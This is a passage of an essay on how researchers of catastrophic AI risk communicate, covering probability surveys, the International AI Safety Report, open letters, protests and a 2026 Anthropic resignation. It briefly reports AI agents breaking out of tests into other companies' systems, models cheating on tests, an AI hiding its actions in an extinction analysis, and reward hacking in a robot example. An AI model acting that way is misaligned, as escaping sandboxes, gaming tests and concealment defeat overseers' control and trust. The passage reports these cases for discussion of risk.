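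Some researchers decline to give a probability. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team doubted such probabilities were useful for policy and instead asked how an AI could kill everyone if it tried. The team started from the hypothesis that no scenario would conclusively threaten extinction, and examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. Launching every nuclear warhead would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to restore the species. But a combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, and a few hundred megatons of certain very powerful greenhouse gases would make the planet uninhabitable.

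Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep going after society collapsed. The analysis covers only three routes, and a system smarter than the researchers might find another. The first condition is also open to dispute, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that an AI could kill everyone as a side effect of some other aim. Even so, the analysis can be checked in ways that an estimate of 10% cannot, because a chemist can check its figure for greenhouse gases and a reporter can ask whether any current system meets the four conditions.

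### Asking thousands of researchers

Surveys show the range of many people's estimates rather than one person's guess. In the best-known ones, conducted in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI conferences for predictions about the future. The 2023 survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Semafor reported this under the headline *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*. The headline made researchers appear to agree, but many respondents said zero or close to it, and more than a third gave at least 10%.

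Wording changed the answers a good deal. AI Impacts gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the extinction question. When the question asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI, the median was 10%. This should be no higher than the figure for all causes, because loss of control is only one of them. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* describes another effect, which had also appeared in 2016. People give earlier dates when asked for the year by which something has a 50% chance of happening than when asked for the chance of its happening by a fixed year. In 2023, respondents' middle estimate was that machines would beat people at every task by 2047 but would be able to do every occupation only by 2116, which suggests that few of them had firm views about either date.

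Survey results may also be skewed by who chooses to answer. About one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and refused because he thought many of them assumed the viewpoint of people who expect doom. If half of the participants gave a probability of 5% or more, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 7% to 93%, depending on what the others think. The extremes are very unlikely, but any estimate for the whole group depends heavily on assuming that the researchers who answered resemble those who did not.

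The choice of whom to ask matters even more. The organisers of a 2026 meeting on existential risk polled its participants, and the 59 who agreed to publish their answers gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. These were leading people in AI safety, and people who think the risk is small seldom make a career of working on it, so a high figure is unsurprising.

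A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI, rather than asking for probabilities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "our survey suggests not". This doesn't necessarily conflict with the AI Impacts surveys, because someone can worry most about misinformation, which is already here, and still think that extinction has a 5% chance. According to Tech Brew (2025), four in ten of the researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% supported it. Tech Brew also quotes the team's complaint that a few powerful people drown out the wide range of views among researchers.

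By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. This result should not be read as a rise from four in ten, because the questions differ. It also combines two very different policies, so a researcher who wants six more months of testing would count alongside one who wants a worldwide ban. Reporters who use the figure should give the exact wording of the question, the number of people invited and the number who answered.

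Defining the catastrophe helps because people at least know which event they are judging. For example, in a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people.

A threshold can also be too broad. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used RAND's Delphi technique with 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses and kill fewer than 2,000 people, and a large enough cyberattack or fraud wave would qualify without killing anyone. The University of Queensland's (2026) announcement of the study included a comment by Neil Thompson of MIT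 that people would treat risks at this level as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. His comparison is fair for a million deaths but less so for $100 billion in losses, and a reader of the announcement could easily take every percentage to refer to mass death.

Some surveys ask experts what the risk depends on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts for forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. Compared with slow progress, they thought rapid progress would make a global AI catastrophe about five times as likely, and they expected it to raise losses from cybercrime by 2031 by roughly 52%. These conditional forecasts suit journalists better than a single p(doom) because readers can see which development to watch. Researchers can also score the cybercrime forecast against the outcome, as Tetlock did with political experts' forecasts.

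These surveys cannot establish how likely a catastrophe is, because AI researchers know how the systems work but have no special skill in forecasting wars or laws. The surveys are much better evidence of scientific legitimacy. It is hard to call the question unscientific when thousands of researchers outside the field of catastrophic risk take it seriously enough to give catastrophe a probability above zero.

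### The International AI Safety Report

A consensus report goes further than a survey, because its writers must read the evidence and agree on what to say about it. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024. The first full edition, with 96 experts, followed in January 2025, and the second, with more than 100, in February 2026. An advisory panel nominated by about 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD comments on drafts, but the independent writers and the chair have the final say. The British government provides the secretariat. The report makes no policy recommendations.

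The International AI Safety Report gives no probability of extinction. On loss of control, its 2025 edition stated that some experts think it implausible, some think it likely, and some think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it would be so severe. This summary is accurate, though an editor would rather have a percentage. A researcher who repeats it in an interview is giving a description that a hundred colleagues support, even though they disagree about the risk itself.

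Supporters often compare the report with the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Both review existing research and avoid recommending policies, but their procedures differ. IPCC authors publish every reviewer's comment with their reply, and government delegates approve the summary line by line. This takes years, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily call it propaganda later. Governments do not approve the wording of the AI report. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second, and the procedure did not oblige it to defend a report its own nominee had helped to review.

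Producing the AI report quickly also has drawbacks. OpenAI announced striking results from a new model after the 2025 edition was written, and Bengio had to add a note about them. Shorter updates have since appeared between editions. The report also relies heavily on preprints, which have not been peer reviewed, because journals cannot keep up with the subject. Even the slower IPCC made a famous mistake in its 2007 report, which stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date that traced back to a magazine interview. The IPCC withdrew the claim in 2010 and tightened its procedures after an outside review by the world's science academies. Mistakes in the AI report are more likely, so its writers need an equally public way to correct them.

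Critics have also questioned the balance of the International AI Safety Report. Ireland's member of the panel dissented from the 2024 interim version because he thought its language could leave readers believing that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. Sceptics may suspect that Bengio, one of the best-known people warning about catastrophe, chose writers who share his view, though the report gives sceptics more space than you would expect if he had. The United Nations appointed its own 40-member scientific panel on AI in February 2026, so people can compare the report's conclusions with those of a second body.

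It is hard to tell whether the report has raised the standing of catastrophic risk research. Climate science already had university departments, journals and decades of measurements when the IPCC was founded in 1988, so the IPCC was summarising an accepted discipline. The AI report covers loss of control, which is disputed, alongside the accepted subjects of bias, fraud and job losses. That may improve the standing of the disputed subject among other scientists, but nobody has asked them whether it does.

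The IPCC's vocabulary may be more useful to AI researchers than its procedure. IPCC reports use "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "very unlikely" for 10% or less, and they state confidence in the evidence separately. Even so, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that people took "very likely" to mean much less than 90% and "very unlikely" to mean much more than 10%. People understood the terms better when a number appeared next to the word. Similarly, one reader may take Christiano's "meaningful risk" to mean 1% and another 30%.

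### Advice for interviews

The best recent guidance for AI researchers who talk to reporters comes from the neighbouring field of natural language processing. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) applies general advice from the US National Academies and a European Union project to words that imply AI has a mind, inflated expectations and ethical failures. Wilson gives recommendations and examples but does not test whether following them changes what readers believe.

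Words such as "learn", "predict" and "reason" have technical meanings that the public does not share. Wilson recommends explaining what such a word means in context, replacing it where a plainer one exists, and describing the test behind the claim. He also advises tolerating reporters' metaphors. People talk about lamps and umbrellas as if they had minds, so a researcher can accept a metaphor as natural and then explain where it fails. This matters even more for research on catastrophic risk, whose vocabulary includes "deceive", "scheme" and "want". Instead of saying that a model "lied", which invites an argument about consciousness, a researcher can say that it reported passing a test it had failed, and in what share of runs. A sceptical colleague can then try to reproduce the result.

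Wilson recalls the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after researchers had promised too much. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Wilson admits that one careful interviewee is unlikely to change the public's view, but thinks the field loses little by being realistic compared with what it loses when interest suddenly collapses. Wilson is discussing promises, but the same reasoning applies to warnings, because reporters who feel misled about a date may ignore the next warning, even if it is better founded.

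When reporters ask about harmful work, Wilson advises researchers to explain what someone should have done differently, or why nobody should have attempted it. He cites an experiment in which researchers shocked the moderators of a Reddit forum by secretly placing a chatbot there to study how persuasive it was. An interviewee from an AI company could follow this advice by describing the company's safety failures before the reporter raises them.

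Interviewees can also discuss recorded incidents, not just probabilities. The week Coxon resigned, Hall (2026) reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts thought incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic. A listener who doubts that AI will kill everyone may still agree that a company should not lose control of its own software.

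### A form of words

A researcher who wants to give a number can prepare an answer like the following, with their own figures in place of these:

> "Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at almost everything, and nobody knows how to keep such a system under control. I think there is roughly a one in ten chance that AI kills most people by 2036 if companies carry on as they are, and a much smaller chance if governments make them prove their systems are safe first. That's my judgement, since nobody can calculate the odds, and colleagues I respect would say one in a hundred or one in two. We have measured some models cheating on their tests, and I'd worry less if we could predict when they will do it. Most likely we'll all still be here in 2036, but that wouldn't mean I was wrong to warn you."

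The answer names the event, so nobody can confuse it with a $100 billion loss, and gives a date. It states what the figure depends on, so the listener learns that a law could help. It separates the guess from the measurement and names a discovery that would change the speaker's mind. The last sentence tells people what they will probably see, as the European Space Agency did in January 2025.

A television interview may leave time for only two sentences, which is enough for a researcher to state the event, the date and the disagreement among experts: "I'd say there's a one in ten chance that AI kills most people by 2036 if nothing changes. Other experts think I'm far too high or far too low." If the interviewer wants only the number, it is better to refuse than to give it without this context, because it will end up in a list beside Amodei's and Irving's estimates.

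Researchers who have no number they would defend should not invent one. They can use the three-way description from the *International AI Safety Report* and then talk about a result they know well. A reporter who is refused a number may quote someone bolder, but sending the full answer in writing before the interview reduces that risk. Researchers can also ask the reporter to keep the word "could" and the condition in the headline, although an editor often writes the headline and may never see the request.

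## Signing statements, protesting and resigning in public

A researcher who tells a reporter how likely a catastrophe is will usually then have to say what should be done about it, which is advocacy because it urges a policy. Some researchers also turn to activism, such as marching, blocking an office or announcing their resignation to millions of people. Many scientists fear that advocacy and activism will damage their credibility, and social scientists have tested whether this happens, mostly using fictional climate scientists.

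### Experiments on advocacy and public trust

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. The post had six versions, ranging from a plain report of findings to support for a particular policy. A co-author writes in The Conversation that readers trusted the scientist about equally whether he described evidence, urged action in general or argued for cutting emissions from coal plants. He lost credibility only when he recommended more nuclear power stations, and Eos reports that the loss was slight. When the paper came out in 2017, the climate scientist Simon Donner warned colleagues not to read it as a "green light" to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

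In *Controversy matters* (2017), Beall, Myers and colleagues gave 2,453 readers newspaper articles on four topics and varied how divisive the scientist's proposal was. Readers trusted a scientist less if he wanted compulsory flu vaccination than if he only described the dangers of flu. But they trusted him more if he wanted compulsory measures against severe weather, and a divisive proposal on climate change made almost no difference, according to the corrected figures in Beall and colleagues' *Correction* (2019). Trust seems to have depended more on what the scientist proposed than on whether he proposed anything. An AI researcher who asks for safety tests may therefore lose less trust than one who asks for a worldwide ban, but nobody has run that experiment.

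Taking sides in an election is riskier. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, gave half of 4,260 Americans a summary of the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in 2020, and the other half a notice about the journal's new design. Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less. Only about 23% of them asked to read its articles on whether vaccines worked against new variants, compared with 37% of Trump supporters in the control group. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and there was little sign that anyone changed their mind about the candidates. The loss of trust was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had not expected an endorsement as among those who had. An organisation that people already see as a campaigner may therefore lose less trust by taking sides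 than a journal or a university would.

Studies of protest seem to conflict. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, gave 2,856 Americans a news story about a protest against offshore oil drilling. In some versions an environmental scientist joined the protest, in others he only endorsed it, and in the rest no scientist appeared. Readers trusted environmental scientists equally in all three cases. The scientist's support also changed neither readers' views on drilling nor the amount they gave to climate charities.

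*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) found that activism can lower a scientist's credibility. In the first study, 491 Americans rated a scientist who attended rallies as slightly less competent than one who gave talks and interviews. In the second, 636 people read about a scientist who was arrested for blocking a railway and another who kept to research and teaching. They rated the credibility of the arrested scientist's conclusions at 6.7 out of 10 and the other's at 8.2. After reading about the arrest, they also trusted other scientists in the field slightly less.

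Unless otherwise noted, the table gives results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Source | People | Who took a position | Compared with | Change in their own credibility | Change in trust in other scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Conversation | Over 1,200 | Scientist backing climate policies on Facebook | Scientist reporting findings | None noticeable, except a loss over nuclear power | None noticeable |
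| Beall and colleagues | 2,453 | Scientist urging compulsory flu vaccination | Scientist describing flu's dangers | −0.38 points on an eight-point scale | Not measured |
| Zhang | 4,260 | *Nature* endorsing Biden (Trump supporters' ratings) | *Nature* announcing a new design | −0.85 for knowledge, −0.63 for impartiality | −0.13 to −0.16 |
| Dablander and colleagues | 2,856 | Scientist joining a protest | Scientist endorsing it, or no scientist | No clear change | None |
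| Thürmer and colleagues, first study | 491 | Scientist attending rallies | Scientist speaking to the media | −0.15 for competence | Not measured |
| Thürmer and colleagues, second study | 636 | Scientist arrested at a blockade | Scientist who only researches and teaches | −0.63 for expertise | −0.25 |

The two studies conflict largely because they made different comparisons. Everyone in Dablander's experiment read about a protest, so nobody judged a scientist who had stayed at work. Thürmer's team included such a scientist but made them unusually likeable, a teacher who organises lectures and openly answers students' questions. Each participant also rated the two scientists one after the other, which encourages a comparison that newspaper readers rarely make. The credibility a scientist loses by getting arrested probably lies somewhere between nothing and Thürmer's figures.

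All these researchers measured the public's trust, but scientific legitimacy depends on colleagues, who may be more or less forgiving. In surveys that Thürmer and colleagues cite, scientists mostly approve of environmental activism, and about a tenth worry that protesting could conflict with their role. *Actions speak louder than words* describes a large survey in which 23% of scientists had joined legal protests and 10% had taken part in civil disobedience. But scientists who care about the climate are probably more likely to answer such surveys, and a scientist who approves of protest in general might not vote to hire a protester.

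*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) came closer to the question with an experiment in which AI experts read one of four texts chosen at random: a warning by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay from 2000, a vivid forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news story about AI. The survey had 111 respondents, or about 28 for each text, so it could have detected only a large difference between the texts. It tested the effect of reading an argument in private, not how experts judge a colleague who signs a letter or joins a march.

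### The pause letter of March 2023

In the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asking governments to impose the pause if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. The institute had to remove some early names that pranksters had added.

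No company paused. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the letter lacked technical detail, and Musk announced his own AI company that July, which made it easy to question his motives for signing. Politicians were more receptive. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI law wrote that they agreed with the letter's core message, though not with its more alarming claims, and called for an international summit. Their statement is unusually direct evidence of the letter's influence, but the law was already two years into drafting.

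The letter deepened a division among scientists. Its first footnote cited a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of language models. Within days they replied that the letter exaggerated what AI could do and overlooked the people AI was already harming. They had university posts, citations and their own reasons to restrain AI companies, so they could have been valuable allies. By sending them a draft, the organisers might at least have learned of the objection before reporters did.

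The signatures also didn't show why people had signed. Two MIT students interviewed some of the first signatories and found that many worried more about the race between companies than about extinction, so the number of signatures did not measure how many people meant to warn of extinction.

### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety tried a different approach in May 2023, with a 22-word statement that called for making the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy and committed signatories to nothing, so people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it. So could the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had paused in March.

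The statement's clearest effect was to make public an opinion that many scientists already held. A doctoral student who wanted to study the subject could now point to Geoffrey Hinton's signature, and a professor who called the subject fringe had to explain why so many leading scientists had signed.

Politicians quickly took up the theme. *Big bang, low bar* reports that the question of extinction reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the Bletchley Park summit that November. In Britain, though, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the heads of the three companies six days before the statement came out, and their joint communiqué already mentioned existential threats. He announced the summit about a week after the statement, which may have helped him justify a plan he already had.

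There is no sign that public statements and protests changed the typical AI researcher's opinion. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5% in 2022 and 5% again in late 2023. The release of ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement came between the two surveys. The median can stay the same while opinions at either end change, and different people answered each time, but a large shift among researchers would probably have changed it.

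### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a much more demanding statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed, and so did people who agree on little else, including Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 others added their names within weeks, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

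If Zhang's result carries over to AI, a list that includes both Bannon and Rice is safer than one drawn from a single party, because neither side's voters can easily treat it as the other side's cause. But a hundred thousand signatures are little evidence of what specialists think. The condition for lifting the ban is better designed, because it leaves the decision partly to scientists, including sceptics, so a researcher who doubts the danger could support the process. However, the statement does not define broad agreement or specify who would measure it, and its critics objected that nobody could prove superintelligence safe without doing some of the research that a ban might stop.

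No government has adopted the ban. Axios reported in September 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed his own ban and was calling senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. The statement may have made his proposal easier to defend, but the rogue AI agents of that summer are at least as likely to have done so.

### Street protests and hunger strikes

Protesters have gathered outside AI companies' offices since 2023, when Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the campaign group PauseAI. The crowds have usually been small. A photograph in Hall's article shows demonstrators in San Francisco in July 2026 behind a banner reading "Stop the AI Race".

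The protesters have made the most progress with narrow demands. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report it had promised to publish with such models. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office and got 60 British politicians to sign a letter accusing the company of breaking its pledge. Google had published a report some weeks after the release, well before the letter, but politicians could still check the complaint against the report's publication date without taking a view on extinction.

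In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that lasted about a month. Two other men began one outside Google DeepMind in London, asking its head, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that he would stop developing more powerful models if the other companies did. The strikes got international press coverage, but neither company met the strikers' demands. At Davos the following January, Hassabis told an interviewer that he would support a pause if everyone joined, though it is unclear whether the strike influenced him.

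The climate experiments are a limited guide here. Few of these protesters were working AI scientists, so readers had less reason to blame the profession for them. But the public knows less about AI research than about climate research, and may be quicker to assume a hunger striker is typical of everyone who worries about AI.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting large amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

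Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, said two days later that 100 million people had seen the posts, but X counts views, so one person can count several times. The blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) put the figure at 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike had when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Leike made a similar complaint and had more authority as a leader of OpenAI's alignment work, so Coxon's larger audience probably owed more to timing than to his standing or message. Forlini, a reporter at Fortune, points to public anger about data centres, fear for jobs, and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

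Colleagues' reactions also helped. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his reply within hours, and his post alone had 40 million views by 10 September. Zeteo collected similar posts. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said the fear was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said his job there had been to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI gave no probability of extinction but called the pace of development terrifying.

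These posts are good evidence that some people inside the companies are frightened, but weaker evidence of how many, because employees who disagreed had less reason to reply. They also can't show whether the fear is justified, which depends on what the systems can do.

The companies did not deny much. Paddo reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building. Neither company answered Scientific American's request for comment.

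Some security experts thought Coxon and Hubinger had misread the recent break-ins. Artem Dinaburg, of the security firm Trail of Bits, told Hall that the break-ins had generally been security incidents. He admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work, but thought better security practice was a more attainable place to start. Others were less sure that old methods would be enough. Nidhi Aggarwal, of the security company HackerOne, warned that a motivated group of 10,000 cooperating agents would eventually find a way in. In July, Anthropic blamed three break-ins by its models mainly on badly run tests. In September, after finding a fourth, it said the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had also played a part.

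Forlini's main criticism was that Coxon gave the public nothing to act on. Coxon named no project to cancel, no law to pass and no meeting at which managers had ignored a warning, and he published no emails. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". Coxon may have had good reasons for this, since AI companies bind their staff to confidentiality and some details could help attackers. But other scientists could not check his account, and he could have named a policy without revealing secrets.

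Much of the hostility concerned motives, and many people took the warnings for marketing. That charge fits Coxon poorly, because he left two months before his share options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). Beall and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted speakers more when they seemed to act against their own interests. Coxon's colleagues who agreed with him but kept their jobs lacked that advantage. Zeteo's writers asked whether it wasn't Hubinger's own job to produce the missing plan, and whether Wang didn't bear some personal responsibility.

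Coverage lasted longer than a day or two. WNYC's *On the Media* was still examining the debate on 19 September, in *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026). The effect on experts is unknown. The November survey of AI researchers can't show whether Coxon changed anyone's mind, because it was conducted only afterwards. The summer's break-ins could also have caused any change in researchers' views.

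### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics have objected to these campaigns since the pause letter. A *Nature* editorial of June 2023 urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm. Its editors argued that such talk feeds an international race to build AI and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in 2024 that a focus on extinction takes attention from more important present problems. Many of the critics are established scholars, and some may referee papers and sit on hiring committees, so the objection matters for the field's legitimacy whether or not it is right.

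Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether headlines about AI catastrophe make people less worried about AI's present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read five headlines about AI's catastrophic dangers, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Reading about catastrophe raised participants' belief that AI could cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not reliably reduce their worry about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

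One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third, larger experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance, so the earlier result was probably noise.

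The experiments show that people who read a few headlines can worry about two things at once. Critics are mostly concerned with resources that are harder to share, such as ministers' time, newspaper space and research money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on institutions as an open question.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the critics' argument and looked for evidence of each effect it blames on extinction talk. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. They add that more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the statements that critics complain about,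 so the paper is not neutral. It also puts the burden of proof on the critics, so it only has to show that nobody has demonstrated a distraction, which is easier than showing that none occurred.

Government actions give mixed evidence on whether concern about extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 civil society organisations and experts complained that its narrow focus on the most advanced systems had excluded the people AI was already affecting. Yet the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI in hiring, policing and credit, and also sets duties for the most powerful general models. To settle the question, someone would have to count the parliamentary hours, regulators' staff and grants that went to each kind of risk before and after 2023, and compare the changes with those for a technology that had no extinction debate.

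Campaigners can reduce the problem whatever the count would show. Rules on independent testing, incident reporting and whistleblower protection help against both kinds of harm, so both Gebru and Bengio could sign a letter asking for them.

### A separate activist wing or scientists who campaign

A field can leave campaigning to separate organisations, or its scientists can campaign themselves. Some evidence favours separation. Thürmer's participants rated the scientist who broke the law lower, and Dablander's participants did not support the cause more when a scientist joined. If both results hold for AI, a researcher who gets arrested risks losing some trust and does little to advance the policy. A separate group can also make demands that a university department could not.

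Radical groups may increase support for moderate ones. The psychologist Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after the group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%. The gain was small, and the survey had no comparison group of people who had not heard of the blockade.

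One argument against separation is that campaigns need experts. Only insiders knew what people at Anthropic believed, and Coxon's warning spread much further after Hubinger confirmed it. Campaigners without scientists are also more likely to get facts wrong. Supporters of scientists' activism add that scientists who call something an emergency but do nothing about it will seem not to believe it. This is plausible, but Thürmer's participants rated the activist scientists as more hypocritical than the others.

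Outsiders may ignore the separation between a laboratory and a protest group. Academics already judge cautious researchers by strangers' posts on a web forum, so a separate name and bank account will not always protect the laboratory from the group's reputation. Speaking as a private citizen, which Thürmer and colleagues suggest, does not help much either. When Wang wrote that she was posting in a personal capacity, Zeteo's writers mocked her for naming two employers in the same post.

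It seems best to divide public advocacy between researchers and separate campaign organisations. Researchers can testify to what they have seen or measured and sign statements on questions they study. Organisations that do not run experiments or referee papers can plan marches and choose slogans, and a researcher who wants to campaign full time can move to one of them. This separation is harder for an institute such as MIRI, which has done both research and campaigning under one name, so critics can now dismiss its technical papers as campaign material.

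Whichever arrangement a field chooses, some signs of trouble are easy to watch for:

- The same experts sign every letter. Organisers should count how many signatories are new and work outside the field, and worry when the number falls.
- Signatories tell reporters that they meant something else, as many signatories of the pause letter could have done.
- Trust in AI researchers divides by party. Pollsters can ask Republicans and Democrats the same question every year.
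- Researchers hold back a reassuring result, such as a model that behaved well in a test, because it would embarrass the campaign.
- Referees or hiring committees mention a candidate's protests when they should be discussing the work.
- Someone in the movement threatens people. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a threat that it linked to a man formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI. The group said that it was committed to non-violence. Scientists who share a cause with such a group should condemn a threat the same day, and anyone who knows of a plan should go to the police before speaking to a reporter.

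## Gaining a place in universities and journals

Letters and protests can reach politicians, but professors, editors and referees decide what research gets into universities and journals. In the early 2010s, few of them thought catastrophic AI risk belonged in computer science. AI risk researchers began to persuade some of them in January 2015, at a conference closed to reporters.

### The Puerto Rico conference

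The Future of Life Institute brought about 80 people to San Juan for a long weekend. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no media and let nobody share another person's remarks without permission. Professors could therefore admit they were worried, or tell Nick Bostrom he was wrong, without the press reporting it.

The hosts probably mattered as much as the press rule. Nine of the 11 members of the scientific organising committee worked in AI, including the three founders of DeepMind and both authors of the standard textbook. The committee also included Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who a few years earlier had chaired the AI association's panel that doubted runaway self-improvement. An AI researcher would have seen the invitation as coming from colleagues.

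Catastrophe took up a modest share of the programme. One of the four themes was "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with talks by Bostrom, Selman, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, and a panel that included Eliezer Yudkowsky. The other themes were jobs, law, and how and when human-level AI might be built. People could attend without accepting the case for alarm. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AI association and later a critic of the AI Impacts survey, was on the law panel.

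The organisers delayed publicity by about a week. On 11 January, six days after the conference ended, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the letter on research priorities and listed 13 outlets that had covered it, including the BBC. By then reporters had a text that specialists had already signed. The institute later published the programme, the participants' names and many of the slides, so outsiders could see who had attended and what the speakers had argued. Carl Sagan, by contrast, had refused to release the transcript of the closed meeting on nuclear winter.

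The AI association printed the letter in its magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), noting that nearly 7,000 people had signed it, including many of the association's fellows. The letter called for AI systems that do what people want and did not mention extinction. It came with a longer list of research topics, which began with near-term subjects such as AI's effect on the economy. The signatures are good evidence that AI researchers supported this research, but they do not show how many signatories expected a catastrophe.

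### Five problems with a cleaning robot

In June 2016, Dario Amodei and five co-authors at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley released "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Two of them, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had attended the 2015 Puerto Rico conference on the future of AI. The paper described five ways a machine learning system could cause accidents, and illustrated each with the same imaginary robot.

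| Problem | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because its objective doesn't mention the vase |
| Reward hacking | It earns its reward by seeing no mess, so it stops looking |
| Scalable oversight | Its owner has no time to check each decision about what is rubbish |
| Safe exploration | While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
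| Distributional shift | Habits that it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory |

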